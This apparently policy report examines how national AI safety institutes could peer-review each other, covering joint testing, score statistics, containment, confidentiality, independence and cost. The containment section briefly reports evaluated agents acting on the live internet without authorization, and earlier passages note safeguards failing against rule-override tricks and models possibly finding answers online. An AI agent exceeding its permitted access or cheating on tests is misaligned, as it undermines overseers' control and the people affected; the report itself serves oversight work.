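The pilot was meant to help members discuss their approaches and begin building common practices, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report on the much larger multilingual exercise in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*. They found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. According to the European Commission, the network published its results from testing agents at its 2025 meeting in Vancouver. South Korea and Singapore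 have also tested agents together, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute reports in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

All ten members except the US took part in the multilingual and agent exercises, although the cyber tests used the US institute's version of one benchmark. The US institute, which perhaps has the closest ties to the main developers, has therefore not compared its work with the others' since the pilot.

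These exercises divided work among the institutes more than they compared the institutes. In the multilingual exercise and the fraud tests, Singapore ran the models, and the other institutes translated the tasks and marked the answers. Japan and Australia repeated the multilingual tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a slightly different computing environment changed the results. In the cyber tests, three institutes ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched, and then each varied different settings. Seah and colleagues present those results mainly by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute.

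Even so, the exercises reveal several reasons why institutes might get different scores, including faults in the test itself. In the cyber tests, a keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task gave the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. An institute that corrected the mistake would report a higher score than one that did not.

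Language and law also affected the results. Canada found that agents sometimes completed a harmful task in English but only part of it in Farsi, because they were worse at using the translated tools, not because they were safer. One prompt in the Cantonese tests was meant to involve a copyright violation but concerned T.S. Eliot, whose work was out of copyright in Canada, so annotators in two countries could correctly mark the same answer differently.

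The effect of a setting also depended on the model and the task. South Korea varied the temperature in the fraud and data leak tests and found no significant difference for the model it used. In the cyber tests, higher temperatures reduced one model's success rate. Two institutes that each test at their own usual temperature could therefore get similar results for one model and different results for another.

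### How measurement laboratories compare results

National measurement laboratories, which maintain a country's standards for quantities such as mass, length and voltage, have a more developed method. In 1999 their directors signed the Mutual Recognition Arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), under which laboratories accept each other's measurements if they can show that the results agree.

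In a comparison, a pilot laboratory sends round a stable object, such as a weight or an electrical resistor. Each participant measures it with its own equipment and reports a value and an uncertainty, normally without seeing the other results. The pilot calculates a reference value and each laboratory's deviation from it. If the deviation is too large for the reported uncertainty to explain, the laboratory must find the error or claim less accuracy.

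The laboratories also need a quality system, usually one that meets ISO/IEC 17025. Outside experts check its training, equipment, records and methods, often during a visit. Experts from other laboratories then review the measurement capabilities that a laboratory claims before these appear in a public database. The review of the quality system shows whether a laboratory that got the right answer in the comparison is likely to do so again.

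AI institutes could copy both parts. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, could replace the travelling weight. Each institute would run the same file on the same tasks and submit its score before seeing the other institutes' scores. The organisers would keep the tasks secret until the comparison began, so that nobody could tune a test to them. A model that runs on a company's servers would be less suitable because, as NAAIMES warns, providers may run the same model in ways that materially change its abilities.

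Some members are already linked to bodies with the necessary experience. NIST, which houses the US institute, is the US national measurement laboratory and takes part in the arrangement. The French national measurement laboratory is one of the bodies that INESIA coordinates.

The main difficulty is that a model's pass rate depends partly on the prompts, tools and time used in the test, whereas an object's mass is the same whoever measures it. The average of the institutes' scores would therefore be a poor reference value. If one institute gets a much higher score than the others by legitimate means, it has shown an ability that they missed. Reviewers would have to rule out other explanations for a high score, such as a lenient judge or a model that found the answers online.

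### When a difference points to a problem

Suppose two institutes each run the same model once on the same 200 tasks. Institute A reports 120 passes (60%) and Institute B reports 110 (55%). The standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For A, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and B's is nearly the same.

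The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true pass rate, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. It runs from 53% to 67% for A and from 48% to 62% for B. To compare the two, the reviewers square the standard errors, add them and take the square root, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points for the difference. The plausible difference then runs from about 5 points in B's favour to 15 points in A's, so chance alone could explain the gap.

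| Case | Institute A | Institute B | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | What reviewers should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, small gap | 60% | 55% | 5 points | −5 to +15 | Not treat the scores as evidence of a problem |
| 200 tasks, large gap | 60% | 42% | 18 points | +8 to +28 | Look for a difference in method |
| 2,000 tasks, small gap | 60% | 55% | 5 points | +2 to +8 | Look for a difference in method, probably a minor one |

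This calculation treats the two sets of tasks as unrelated, but the institutes used the same tasks, so reviewers can learn more by comparing the results task by task. Suppose that in the first case A's run passed 14 tasks that B's failed, B's passed 4 that A's failed, and the results matched on the other 182. The plausible gap is now only about 1 to 9 points, so chance is no longer a good explanation. Reviewers can also inspect the 18 tasks where the results differed. They might find that B's judge marked some correct answers as wrong, or that B's agents ran out of time.

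Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks give less information than one attempt at each of 200 tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. An institute that counted them as 200 independent results would report too narrow an interval. NIST AI 800-3 describes a statistical method that accounts for this and demonstrates it on 22 models and three benchmarks. The UK institute built software for similar analysis, which the network used in its cyber tests.

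A difference between two institutes' scores that chance can't explain is a reason to investigate, not a finding against either institute. Institute A may have tried to find the most the model could do, while institute B measured how it performs in ordinary use. Both scores would then be correct, and the only possible fault would be a report that didn't make the test's purpose clear. Two institutes could also both report 60% but disagree on which tasks the model passed, so equal scores don't rule out a problem.

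### Containment of models under test

Testers often give agents tools, computing power and sometimes internet access. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had acted on the live internet without authorization. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes this partly to the decision to allow open internet access and to a lack of monitoring designed for the evaluation. It also mentions plans for a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

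A visiting team would ask who approves internet access for a test, which connections are possible, who watches the agents, and how staff can stop them. It would read records of past incidents and near misses. It could also watch staff set up a test and run a drill, much as nuclear reviewers watch inspectors at work.

The network has no agreed text on containment. NAAIMES recommends isolating the test environment and switching off internet access where it is not essential, but mainly to stop models from cheating. The UK institute's own guidelines on isolating agents recommend adapting the set-up to each evaluation. The members could base a common standard on these guidelines, since the institute has had to test them against its own experience.

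A containment check can soon be out of date, because a set-up that was adequate for last year's agents may not hold this year's. Reviewers might also see only the standard arrangements, while the risk lies in an exception that someone approved for one difficult test. They should therefore ask for a list of exceptions as well as the rules.

Containment can also conflict with elicitation. An agent without internet access may do worse than it would in real use, so one reviewer might ask the host to loosen restrictions while another asks it to tighten them. The team would have to resolve this disagreement before writing its findings. A possible compromise is to let agents reach only approved sites or simulated copies of them.

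### Security of confidential access

Reviewers would check who can use the models and information that developers share in confidence, whether staff lose access when they change jobs, how the institute stores keys and files, and what it deletes when a test ends. They could pick a few names from the list of users and ask why each person needs access.

The best-known general standard for managing information security is ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to protect confidential information. Each institute must also follow its own government's security rules and the terms it agreed with each developer. The two international standards would give reviewers a common basis, but they were not written for unreleased AI models. An institute's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could cover its office systems but not the systems where researchers run the models.

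Reviewers could also have trouble getting evidence. The host's agreement with a developer may forbid it to show them anything about a model, and some of the government's security rules may be secret. Reviewers could still ask staff to demonstrate how they would receive, store and delete a model that is already public, but this would not prove that staff had followed the same steps with a confidential one.

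### Independence from developers and from ministers

An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid upsetting developers. Reviewers would ask to see the testing agreements, above all any clause that lets a company approve, delay or edit a report. They could compare the draft a company received with the final version and ask the reason for each change. They would also check whether staff own shares in an AI company, recently worked at one, or plan to join one.

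ISO/IEC 17025 is a useful standard for reviewing an institute's impartiality. It requires a laboratory not to let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality, and to keep looking for risks to it. It does not forbid contact with the companies whose products the laboratory tests, so reviewers could accept frequent contact with OpenAI or Anthropic and ask how the institute manages the risk.

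No equivalent text covers independence from ministers, and the IAEA's requirements on effective independence are the closest model. A review team would ask who appoints and dismisses the director, who sets the work programme, and who can stop a publication. It could also list all completed evaluations and ask what happened to each report. This list would be more informative than the organisation chart at the US institute, which, according to AP, stopped publishing its research in 2026.

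An institute is part of the executive, and a minister may legitimately decide which risks it should study. Reviewers would need to separate such decisions from interference with results. A minister who tells an institute to stop testing for bias is changing its remit, but one who asks it to remove a bad result from a finished report is interfering. The members could agree on a rule against such interference without agreeing on what institutes should study.

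Pressure is hardest to detect when it leaves no written trace. Staff may drop a sensitive test because they expect trouble, and a phone call from a ministry may never appear in the files. Interviewing staff without their managers present would help. Reviewers should also be careful with formal guarantees, which seem to have reassured the 2007 team in Japan.

### From a finding to a decision

Reviewers could choose three or four serious results and ask when the institute told the developer about each one, whether the developer fixed the problem, which officials received the result, and what they decided. The dates matter because a report that arrives after a model's release cannot influence the decision to release it.

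The written standards offer little guidance on how evaluation results should be used. ISO/IEC 17025 covers a laboratory's report to its customer, but not what the customer does with it. The members agree that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. The French institute goes further in a post that the AI Security Institute summarises, arguing that evaluators should decide before testing which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. A reviewer could check the test plan for this.

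Reviewers could check whether an institute planned its research to inform a particular decision. If the plan named one, they could ask the official responsible whether the result arrived in time and was clear enough to use. If nobody had a decision in mind, that would be a weakness, although some research is worth doing without one.

A government can read a good report and still reject its advice, so influence is not a reliable measure of an institute's quality. Reviewers can more fairly ask whether recipients replied to serious warnings. Institutes could request a short written reply with each one, saying what the recipient will do and why. A company might refuse, and some institutes would not have the power to require a reply, but reviewers could still count the unanswered warnings.

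## Who would run the reviews, and what they could see and publish

In a nuclear regulatory review, the IAEA takes the government's request, chooses the team, trains reviewers, holds the host's papers, and keeps findings consistent across countries. Somebody would have to do the same for the AI institutes. The IAEA has permanent staff, published guidelines and twenty years of earlier reports. The institutes' network has the UK as coordinator and apparently no staff of its own.

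An official in any member's institute could take requests and keep a calendar. Choosing a team takes more authority, because the organiser must sometimes reject a member's nominee. Training would be awkward at first, since nobody seems to have reviewed an AI institute in this way before. Accreditation bodies that check laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 already train assessors and could help. New reviewers could also practise on an old evaluation from their own institute.

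A host would hand over test plans, incident records and perhaps parts of its agreements with developers, and these would be harder to protect if a government department held them. The IAEA is an international organisation, and its archives have legal protection from national authorities. A British department holding the same papers would be subject to the UK's freedom of information law. A request for them would probably fail, because the law has exemptions for confidential material and for information that could harm international relations, but the host would still be relying on another country's officials and courts.

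Consistency between reviews depends on someone having seen the earlier ones. IAEA staff join every team, so they notice when two teams read the same requirement differently. The network has only ten members, so one experienced official could attend every review and do the same.

### Four ways to organise the work

Before the network first met, *Safer together*, a 2024 essay based on a report by the think tank The Future Society, compared a secretariat that rotates among the members with one that stays in a single country and one inside an intergovernmental organisation such as the OECD. The essay is about coordination in general, but most of its arguments apply to reviews too. Pairs of institutes could also arrange reviews themselves, without a secretariat.

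The UK's role as coordinator comes closest to a secretariat fixed in one country. Such a secretariat can plan for the long term and build experience, but according to the essay, other members may see it as biased and some regions may participate less.

Rotating responsibility for the reviews among members would spread influence, but priorities would change and knowledge could be lost at each handover. To limit this, two members could run the reviews together and replace one of the pair each year. If Canada and Japan started, South Korea might take Canada's place after a year, and Japan's officials would still know the files. The OECD's reviews of foreign aid also use officials from two member countries as examiners, but a permanent secretariat does much of the analysis and drafting. A small institute might struggle without such help.

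The OECD could provide that help. *Safer together* argues that intergovernmental organisations offer legal immunity, neutral ground and ways to share costs fairly, for example in proportion to GDP, but would probably be slower, pay less attention to the most advanced models, and have more trouble getting companies to share resources. Access to company resources matters less for a review than for an evaluation, because reviewers mostly need the institute's records. A more practical problem is that Kenya and Singapore belong to the network but not to the OECD, so the members would need a special agreement giving both an equal say.

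Bilateral reviews could start soonest. The most developed arrangement is between the UK and Canada, which renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible security standards that let each recognise the other's practices, and hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods. They will also share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. They commit only to "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

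The UK and Australia signed a similar memorandum in May 2026 that makes staff exchanges possible, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia also has a memorandum with Canada on exchanging information about methods, tools and evaluations. Peer review does not appear in any of the three texts.

Staff exchanges are not a substitute for peer review. An official on secondment may spend months inside another institute and see more than a visiting team would, but usually works to the host's instructions and does not report on its weaknesses. Having learned how another institute works, these officials would make good reviewers of a third institute, though not of the one where they had just worked.

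The UK, Canada and Australia are linked in pairs, so they could review each other in a circle, with the UK reviewing Canada, Canada reviewing Australia, and Australia reviewing the UK. No institute would review the one that had just reviewed it, which would reduce the temptation to trade favours. All three countries belong to the Five Eyes, so they already have ways of handling secret papers. However, the circle would leave out most of the network, including the members with the least experience.

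| Option | Choosing the team | Training and consistency | Holding the papers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK as coordinator | The UK proposes names and the host can object | One office builds up experience | British government systems, under British law | The UK would organise reviews of its partners and of itself |
| Rotating pair | The two members choose from a common list | Experience passes on each year, with some loss | Papers stay with the host or move between governments | Small institutes may lack the staff |
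| OECD | Its secretariat, after consulting members | Permanent staff, who would need to learn about AI testing | An international organisation with legal protection | Slow to start, and two network members are outside it |
| Bilateral | The visiting institute | Each pair sets its own rules | Existing channels between the two governments | Results are hard to compare, and some members have no partner |

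### The EU's reviews of cybersecurity authorities

The EU has a peer review scheme that needs little central staff. Article 19 of its main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, sets up voluntary peer reviews among member states. The directive requires organisations in important sectors to manage their security risks and report serious incidents, and national authorities enforce these duties.

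At least two countries other than the host choose the experts, using objective and fair criteria that the Cooperation Group had to set by 17 January 2025. The group is a committee of the member states, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Each country must disclose any risk of a conflict of interest before the review starts, and the host can object to a particular expert if it gives good reasons. The Commission and ENISA help write the method but take part in the reviews only as observers.

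A review must cover at least one subject from a list in the directive. The list includes whether an authority has enough money, technology and staff and does its job effectively, and how well the national incident response team works. It also includes whether organisations carry out their security and reporting duties, how countries assist each other, and particular cross-border problems. A host can therefore ask for a narrow review, whereas the IAEA requires ten modules.

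The host's self-assessment is optional. Visits can take place in person or online. The host must provide the information the experts need, except where laws on confidential or classified material, or national security, prevent it. Experts may use what they learn only for the review and may not pass anything sensitive to third parties.

They then write a report with recommendations. The host can comment on the draft, and its comments are attached to the report. The report goes to the Cooperation Group, so the other member states see it, but the host decides whether to publish it in full, with redactions or not at all. The same subject normally can't be reviewed again in that country for two years.

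It is hard to tell how much countries have used the scheme, because the directive doesn't require a public list of reviews and a host can choose not to disclose its own. The scheme also started slowly because many countries were late in turning the directive into national law, a problem unrelated to the scheme's design. In May 2025 the Commission was still warning 19 of them.

The rules on selecting experts are the most useful part of the EU scheme for the AI institutes. Two members could designate a team, declare its conflicts of interest and hear the host's objections without a permanent office. The network could also copy the rule that attaches the host's comments, so that readers see both the finding and the disagreement. But the EU scheme has no mandatory self-assessment or return visit, and the evidence from Japan suggests that a review without a follow-up can achieve little. The scheme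 also relies on much that the network lacks, such as common EU law, which gives the experts a standard and the host a duty to cooperate.

### The UK as organiser, reviewer and host

If the UK coordinated the scheme, it would organise the reviews, supply some of the best qualified reviewers and host a review when its turn came. It could also have written much of the standard. After a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

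The UK institute's partners want its expertise, which may be the bigger problem. In April, after the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries were extremely interested in learning from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A reviewer whose own institute hopes for a joint project or an early look at a British tool has a reason to be polite, so the report on the UK could be too friendly even without UK interference.

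The government also has a political stake in looking competent. Burnham wants to use the UK's G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). A critical review of the British institute shortly before the summit would be embarrassing, and the coordinator would have some control over when reviews take place.

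Moving the whole job away from the UK would be wasteful, because its institute has the largest known budget of any member's and already does the network's paperwork. Having another member handle the UK's own review from start to finish, including the team, the papers and the final edit, would achieve most of the benefit. The members should agree to this before any review begins. British officials should not serve on the team, unlike the IAEA staff who helped to review their own agency in 2024.

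The UK could also offer to host the first review. Its institute is larger and does more kinds of testing than most, so it would be a demanding first case for untrained reviewers. But other governments would find it easier to invite a British-run team after the British institute had gone through a review itself.

### Would the US take part?

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). A US official who proposed inviting foreign reviewers would have to explain to people who may not want to hear it how the visit differed from such a scheme.

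The US remains in the network and would most likely start with a narrow review of measurement practice, covering test design, records and statistics. NIST has long experience of such reviews through the arrangement between national measurement laboratories. The issue of who controls the institute's publications would probably have to wait.

American officials might agree to review other institutes before they agreed to host a review themselves. Other members would benefit from their experience, and the US would learn how its partners test models. Partners might well resent opening their files to an institute that kept its own closed. The members could require every country that sends reviewers to host a review within, say, four years, but the US might then send nobody. A less strict rule would let a country send one observer before it agreed to host, and full reviewers only afterwards.

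A scheme without the US would still be useful to the other nine members, but it would leave out the government institute closest to most of the leading developers. It would also lose the best chance to compare how two institutes test the same unreleased model.

### What reviewers could not see

Classification would keep many reviewers from seeing some of the institutes' most important work. Tests of whether AI models can help with weapons or cyberattacks may use classified information or produce classified results. To see this material, a reviewer needs a security clearance that the host recognises, and the two governments need an agreement on protecting each other's secrets. Such agreements exist between some members. Canada and France announced another in June 2026 that will make it easier to exchange classified information, including on AI, once it is in force, according to EIN Presswire's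 *Prime Minister Carney deepens partnership with France* (2026). A team from six countries would need many such agreements, so a cleared team of two from one partner country is more realistic for classified work.

Unreleased models are also commercially sensitive, because competitors and investors would benefit from knowing what a company's next model can do. Companies may also want to keep foreign officials away from versions with weakened safeguards. But reviewers rarely need to use the model. They could read the records of the earlier tests after the company had released it.

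Agreements with developers may forbid even that. An institute that shows a company's material to outsiders without permission risks losing its access, and most institutes cannot compel a company to restore it. The institute could instead ask, when an agreement is renewed, for a clause that lets named peer reviewers read test records a fixed time after release, under the same duty of confidentiality as its own staff.

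The AI Act requires the Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, to protect business secrets that it obtains from providers. The Act lets it share confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The British and Japanese institutes are not regulatory authorities, so it is doubtful whether their staff could see a provider's file under this provision.

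The host also distorts the sample when it withholds evaluations. Suppose an institute ran 40 evaluations in a year, of which 8 were classified and 12 came under strict agreements with developers. Reviewers who chose five at random from the remaining 20 could not draw conclusions about the other half, which probably includes the tests that matter most for public safety. The host should therefore list all 40, at least by number and general subject, and give a reason for each one it withholds. The report should state how many evaluations the institute ran and how many it withheld.

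Reviewers could learn something about the host institute's classified evaluations through a cleared official from the host country's audit office, who would check a few of them against the questions used for the open work and sign a statement of what was missing. This would be weaker than a foreign review because the auditor answers to the same government as the institute, but it would be better than assuming that the classified work is as good as the open work.

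### Deciding what to share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is the most detailed published proposal on sharing information within the network. It sorts each kind of information by whether it may include a company's proprietary material and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. Under the proposal, the institutes should share information by default if neither applies. If either clearly applies, they should keep it from the network for now and perhaps share it with one trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

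On this test, institutes should freely share lessons about how to run an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident. It is less clear whether they should share early research, forecasts of what future models will do, detailed evaluation methods, and test results for models already on the market. They should withhold pre-release test results, access to the model itself, proprietary information such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

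Thurnherr argues that sharing reduces duplicated work, builds trust between governments, and spares companies from conflicting demands. But companies that feel betrayed may share less information, and methods that draw out a dangerous ability in a test can also help criminals do the same. Sharing too much could also produce a "monoculture" in which every institute relies on the same research. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and expects the paper to need revising if institutes gain the power to compel companies to share information.

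Its advice is about sharing with the entire network, and a review team would be much smaller. Half a dozen people who have signed confidentiality agreements, read a document in the host's office and leave without a copy are less likely to leak it than ten governments with a shared folder. A host could therefore let reviewers see detailed evaluation methods and post-release results even if it would not share them with the whole network.

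According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the Canadian institute's advice on what evaluators should publish also makes exceptions for data on cyberattacks and successful ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

The two positions suggest a split between a public report and a confidential annex, with some material in neither.

| Subject | Public report | Confidential annex | Left out of both |
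|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Number of evaluations, how many the host withheld and why | Subjects of the withheld work, where the host can give them | Classified results |
| Evaluation method | Whether plans, grading and statistics met the agreed text | Faults in particular tests | Test questions on weapons |
| Capability elicitation | Whether staff recorded their effort and kept the final tasks separate | Techniques that the reviewers recommend or criticise | Techniques for attacking a particular unreleased model |
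| Containment | Whether staff follow the rules, and incidents already public | Weaknesses that the host has not yet fixed | Keys and passwords |
| Confidential access | Which security standard applies and whether the host meets it | Failures to remove a user's access | Model weights and other company secrets |
| Independence | Who can delay or change a report, and how often it happened | Relevant clauses in agreements with developers | Names of staff who spoke in confidence |
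| Use of findings | Number of serious warnings sent and answered | Which company or ministry did not reply | Contents of classified warnings |

Members would be tempted to put embarrassing findings in the confidential annex. They could prevent this by requiring every recommendation to appear in the public report, at least in general terms. For example, if agents under test could reach the open internet through a badly configured server, the public report would recommend better control of internet access, and the annex would describe the server. The follow-up team could publish the details once the host had fixed the problem.

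Only the host and the reviewers would receive the annex unless the host agreed to share it with other members. This restriction would let the team write frankly about an institute's relations with a particular company without informing nine other governments. But it would also make it harder for the network to learn from mistakes, so the organiser should write a short note of general lessons after every few reviews, without naming the hosts.

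Publication could follow the IAEA's practice, which leaves the host free to restrict the report. Compulsory publication would be a stricter rule, but some governments would probably then not invite reviewers. The network could instead require hosts to publish at least the recommendations and their own replies. Even this might be too much for the US institute while its assessments remain unpublished, and it would be useful to find that out before a team spends weeks on a visit.

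### The Paris declaration and the G20

In the autumn of 2026, governments took several steps that could support reviews, although all of them mainly concern companies and their models. The Paris declaration of 9 November came out of a meeting of about fifty participants chaired by President Macron. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to use the network's work to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats in one public repository.

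The repository would be the most useful part for reviewers. They could compare an institute's published result with its own records and with other evaluators' results on the same model, much of it before travelling. The declaration also commits developers to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems. This commitment does not cover access to an institute's confidential files, but an institute could cite it when asking a company for the clause on peer reviewers. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers, which might one day help an institute's own staff report pressure from above.

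Reports differ on who signed the declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and says the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. Neither names the UK, whose prime minister joined the meeting by video. The official British summary, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions the institute's expertise but no signature. Only two or three of the network's ten members seem to have signed at the start, although others can still sign.

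The declaration is not binding, and the French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews (2026) points out. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such promises fail if nobody follows them up. Peer review can provide that follow-up, at least for the promises that governments made about evaluation. After the meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries might monitor models in different ways. This would not prevent peer review, because reviewers can judge whether an institute does its own job well without requiring every country to do the same job.

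The UK's G20 presidency could supply a better reference standard. Burnham wants leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. One of its four proposed principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Governments that rely on such experts will need a way to judge their work, and peer review is an obvious candidate for those in government institutes.

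Eight of the network's ten members belong to the G20, counting the EU, and so does China, which is outside the network. A text that all of them accepted would carry more weight than the network's own guidance but would probably be vaguer. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a Politico analysis, reports that few people know what form the compact will take, and that the UK was likely to begin with private talks instead of pressing its plans in Miami.

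In September, 20 countries, including Canada and Germany, asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, Karadeglija reports. Such a body might eventually do for AI institutes what the IAEA does for nuclear regulators, with its own staff and archives. It is years away at best, because the US is opposed and the design is still unwritten. A review between two or three willing institutes would need only an exchange of letters and a text they all accept.

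## What reviews would cost the institutes and add to their capacity

Peer review would take staff away from testing models, both at the institute under review and at the institutes that send reviewers. It is worth having only if it improves the institutes' work enough to make up for the lost testing time, so the number of days it takes matters a good deal.

### The cost of a nuclear-style review

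The IAEA usually sends 12 to 21 experts for 9 to 15 days, which comes to between 108 (12 × 9) and 315 (21 × 15) expert-days on site.

Reviewers also have to prepare before they travel. The IAEA asks them to set aside enough time but doesn't specify how much. If each reviewer needed five working days, preparation would add 60 to 105 days, bringing the total for one review to 168 to 420 days. This excludes travel, training and the two-day preparatory meeting.

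If the network's ten members followed the IAEA's ten-year cycle, they would host one full review a year between them. They would also host about one follow-up mission a year, which would add 77 expert-days if a team of 11 stayed for a week. This would take little staff time, but ten years is too long for AI, where the oldest institutes are only three years old.

A two-year cycle would mean five reviews a year, which would take 540 to 1,575 expert-days on site, or 840 to 2,100 including preparation. Members could then skip separate follow-up missions, because the next full review would take place at about the same time as a follow-up.

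Few institutes publish staff numbers. The UK institute reports over 100 technical staff, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and South Korea planned about 30 staff when it opened its institute. At 220 working days a year, 100 people work 22,000 days and 30 people work 6,600. The table shows what share of that time the reviews would take if one institute supplied every reviewer. The last row covers a smaller kind of review.

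| Format | Reviews a year | Reviewer places a year | Expert-days a year, with preparation | Share of 100 people's time | Share of 30 people's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style, every ten years | 1 | 12–21 | 168–420 | 0.8–1.9% | 2.5–6.4% |
| Nuclear-style, every two years | 5 | 60–105 | 840–2,100 | 3.8–9.5% | 13–32% |
| Small review, every two years | 5 | 15–25 | 120–200 | 0.5–0.9% | 1.8–3.0% |

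If the members shared the work and each did a tenth of the nuclear-style, two-year total, each would spend 84 to 210 staff days a year on reviews, or 1–3% of the time of an institute with 30 staff.

Few people are qualified to do the reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced models. If there are 300, filling 60 to 105 review places a year would take a fifth to about a third of them away from testing for two or three weeks each.

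The host would spend even more staff time. The IAEA expects a self-assessment to take nine months or longer. Two employees working on it full-time for nine months would spend about 330 working days. Five hosts a year would spend about 1,650 days in total, more than the visiting teams would spend on site. An institute that hosted a review every two years would be assessing itself for nine months out of every 24.

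### A smaller review

A more realistic review would have three to five reviewers, cover one or two subjects, and last one working week after the team had studied the records remotely. The visit would take 15 to 25 expert-days, and three days of reading per person would bring the total to between 24 and 40. Five reviews a year would take 120 to 200 expert-days, roughly a tenth of what nuclear-style reviews would take on the same cycle. The host might assign two people to a self-assessment for three weeks and four people to the visitors for the week of the visit, a total of 50 staff-days.

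With so little time, the team would have to choose its subjects well. The French institute, INESIA, addresses the same problem in model testing in its 2026 paper *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, which covers shortages of time, computing power, access and expertise. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, once evaluators have settled which decision their work will inform, they should run quick, light tests to see whether a deeper look is worthwhile, and make the limitations clear in their report. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) similarly recommends a small, focused sample of test cases that can reveal problems early.

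Before a review visit, the host institute could name a decision it had to make, such as whether to hire more people to check automated grading. One reviewer would then spend a day remotely recalculating a score from the stored files. If the result matched the original score and the logs were complete, the team could spend the visit on something else. If files were missing, the team would start with those. If no finding could change the host's plans, the institutes should cancel the review and test models instead.

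Routine benchmark tests would be the easiest subject for a first review, because the network has already agreed on guidance for them. The NAAIMES guidance covers multiple-choice and open-ended tests, mostly of what models can do.

Nuclear regulators also want narrower reviews. In October 2023, 80 participants from 44 countries discussed the lessons of almost two decades of reviews, according to the IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*. They asked the agency to limit later reviews to fewer topics, chosen by analysing where the gaps were. However, they were talking about countries that had already hosted two full reviews, and no AI institute has hosted one. To make up for this, each institute could first write a short self-assessment of all seven subjects that reviewers might examine, from evaluation method to the use of findings.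 The reviewers would then visit to check two of the subjects. They should choose at least one themselves, because a host that chose both could steer them away from its weakest work.

A small team would miss connections between subjects. For example, reviewers of an institute's statistics might notice that staff skipped the repeat runs in their test plan and recommend better planning, without learning that the developer had handed over the model late. A larger team would have had someone reviewing the institute's access to models.

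The team would also have fewer kinds of expertise, since four people cannot include a biologist, a cybersecurity specialist, a statistician, a security auditor and someone who knows how ministries work. Reviewers who came to look at test records would have little reason to interview officials at the ministry or the treasury, so they would probably make no recommendations to the government.

Covering every subject would also take a long time. With two subjects per review and a review every two years, the team would not reach the seventh subject until the fourth review, six years after the first. By then the institute's methods would probably have changed, and the first review's findings would be out of date. The network could therefore offer each institute one fuller review, timed for when its government was deciding on the institute's budget or legal basis.

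### What a review could add

The self-assessment is probably the easiest benefit to get. Participants at the 2023 workshop valued it as a chance for a regulator to think through its own performance, but they also wanted it to take less work. The IAEA had already cut the number of questions by 75%, and Ramzi Jammal, then acting head of the Canadian regulator, called for further simplification. These views come from people who run the reviews or take part in them. Japan provides a more concrete example. Its nuclear regulator had identified its own staff shortage before the reviewers arrived in 2016. An AI institute could assess itself without inviting reviewers, but it would have no deadline and no outsider would check its answers.

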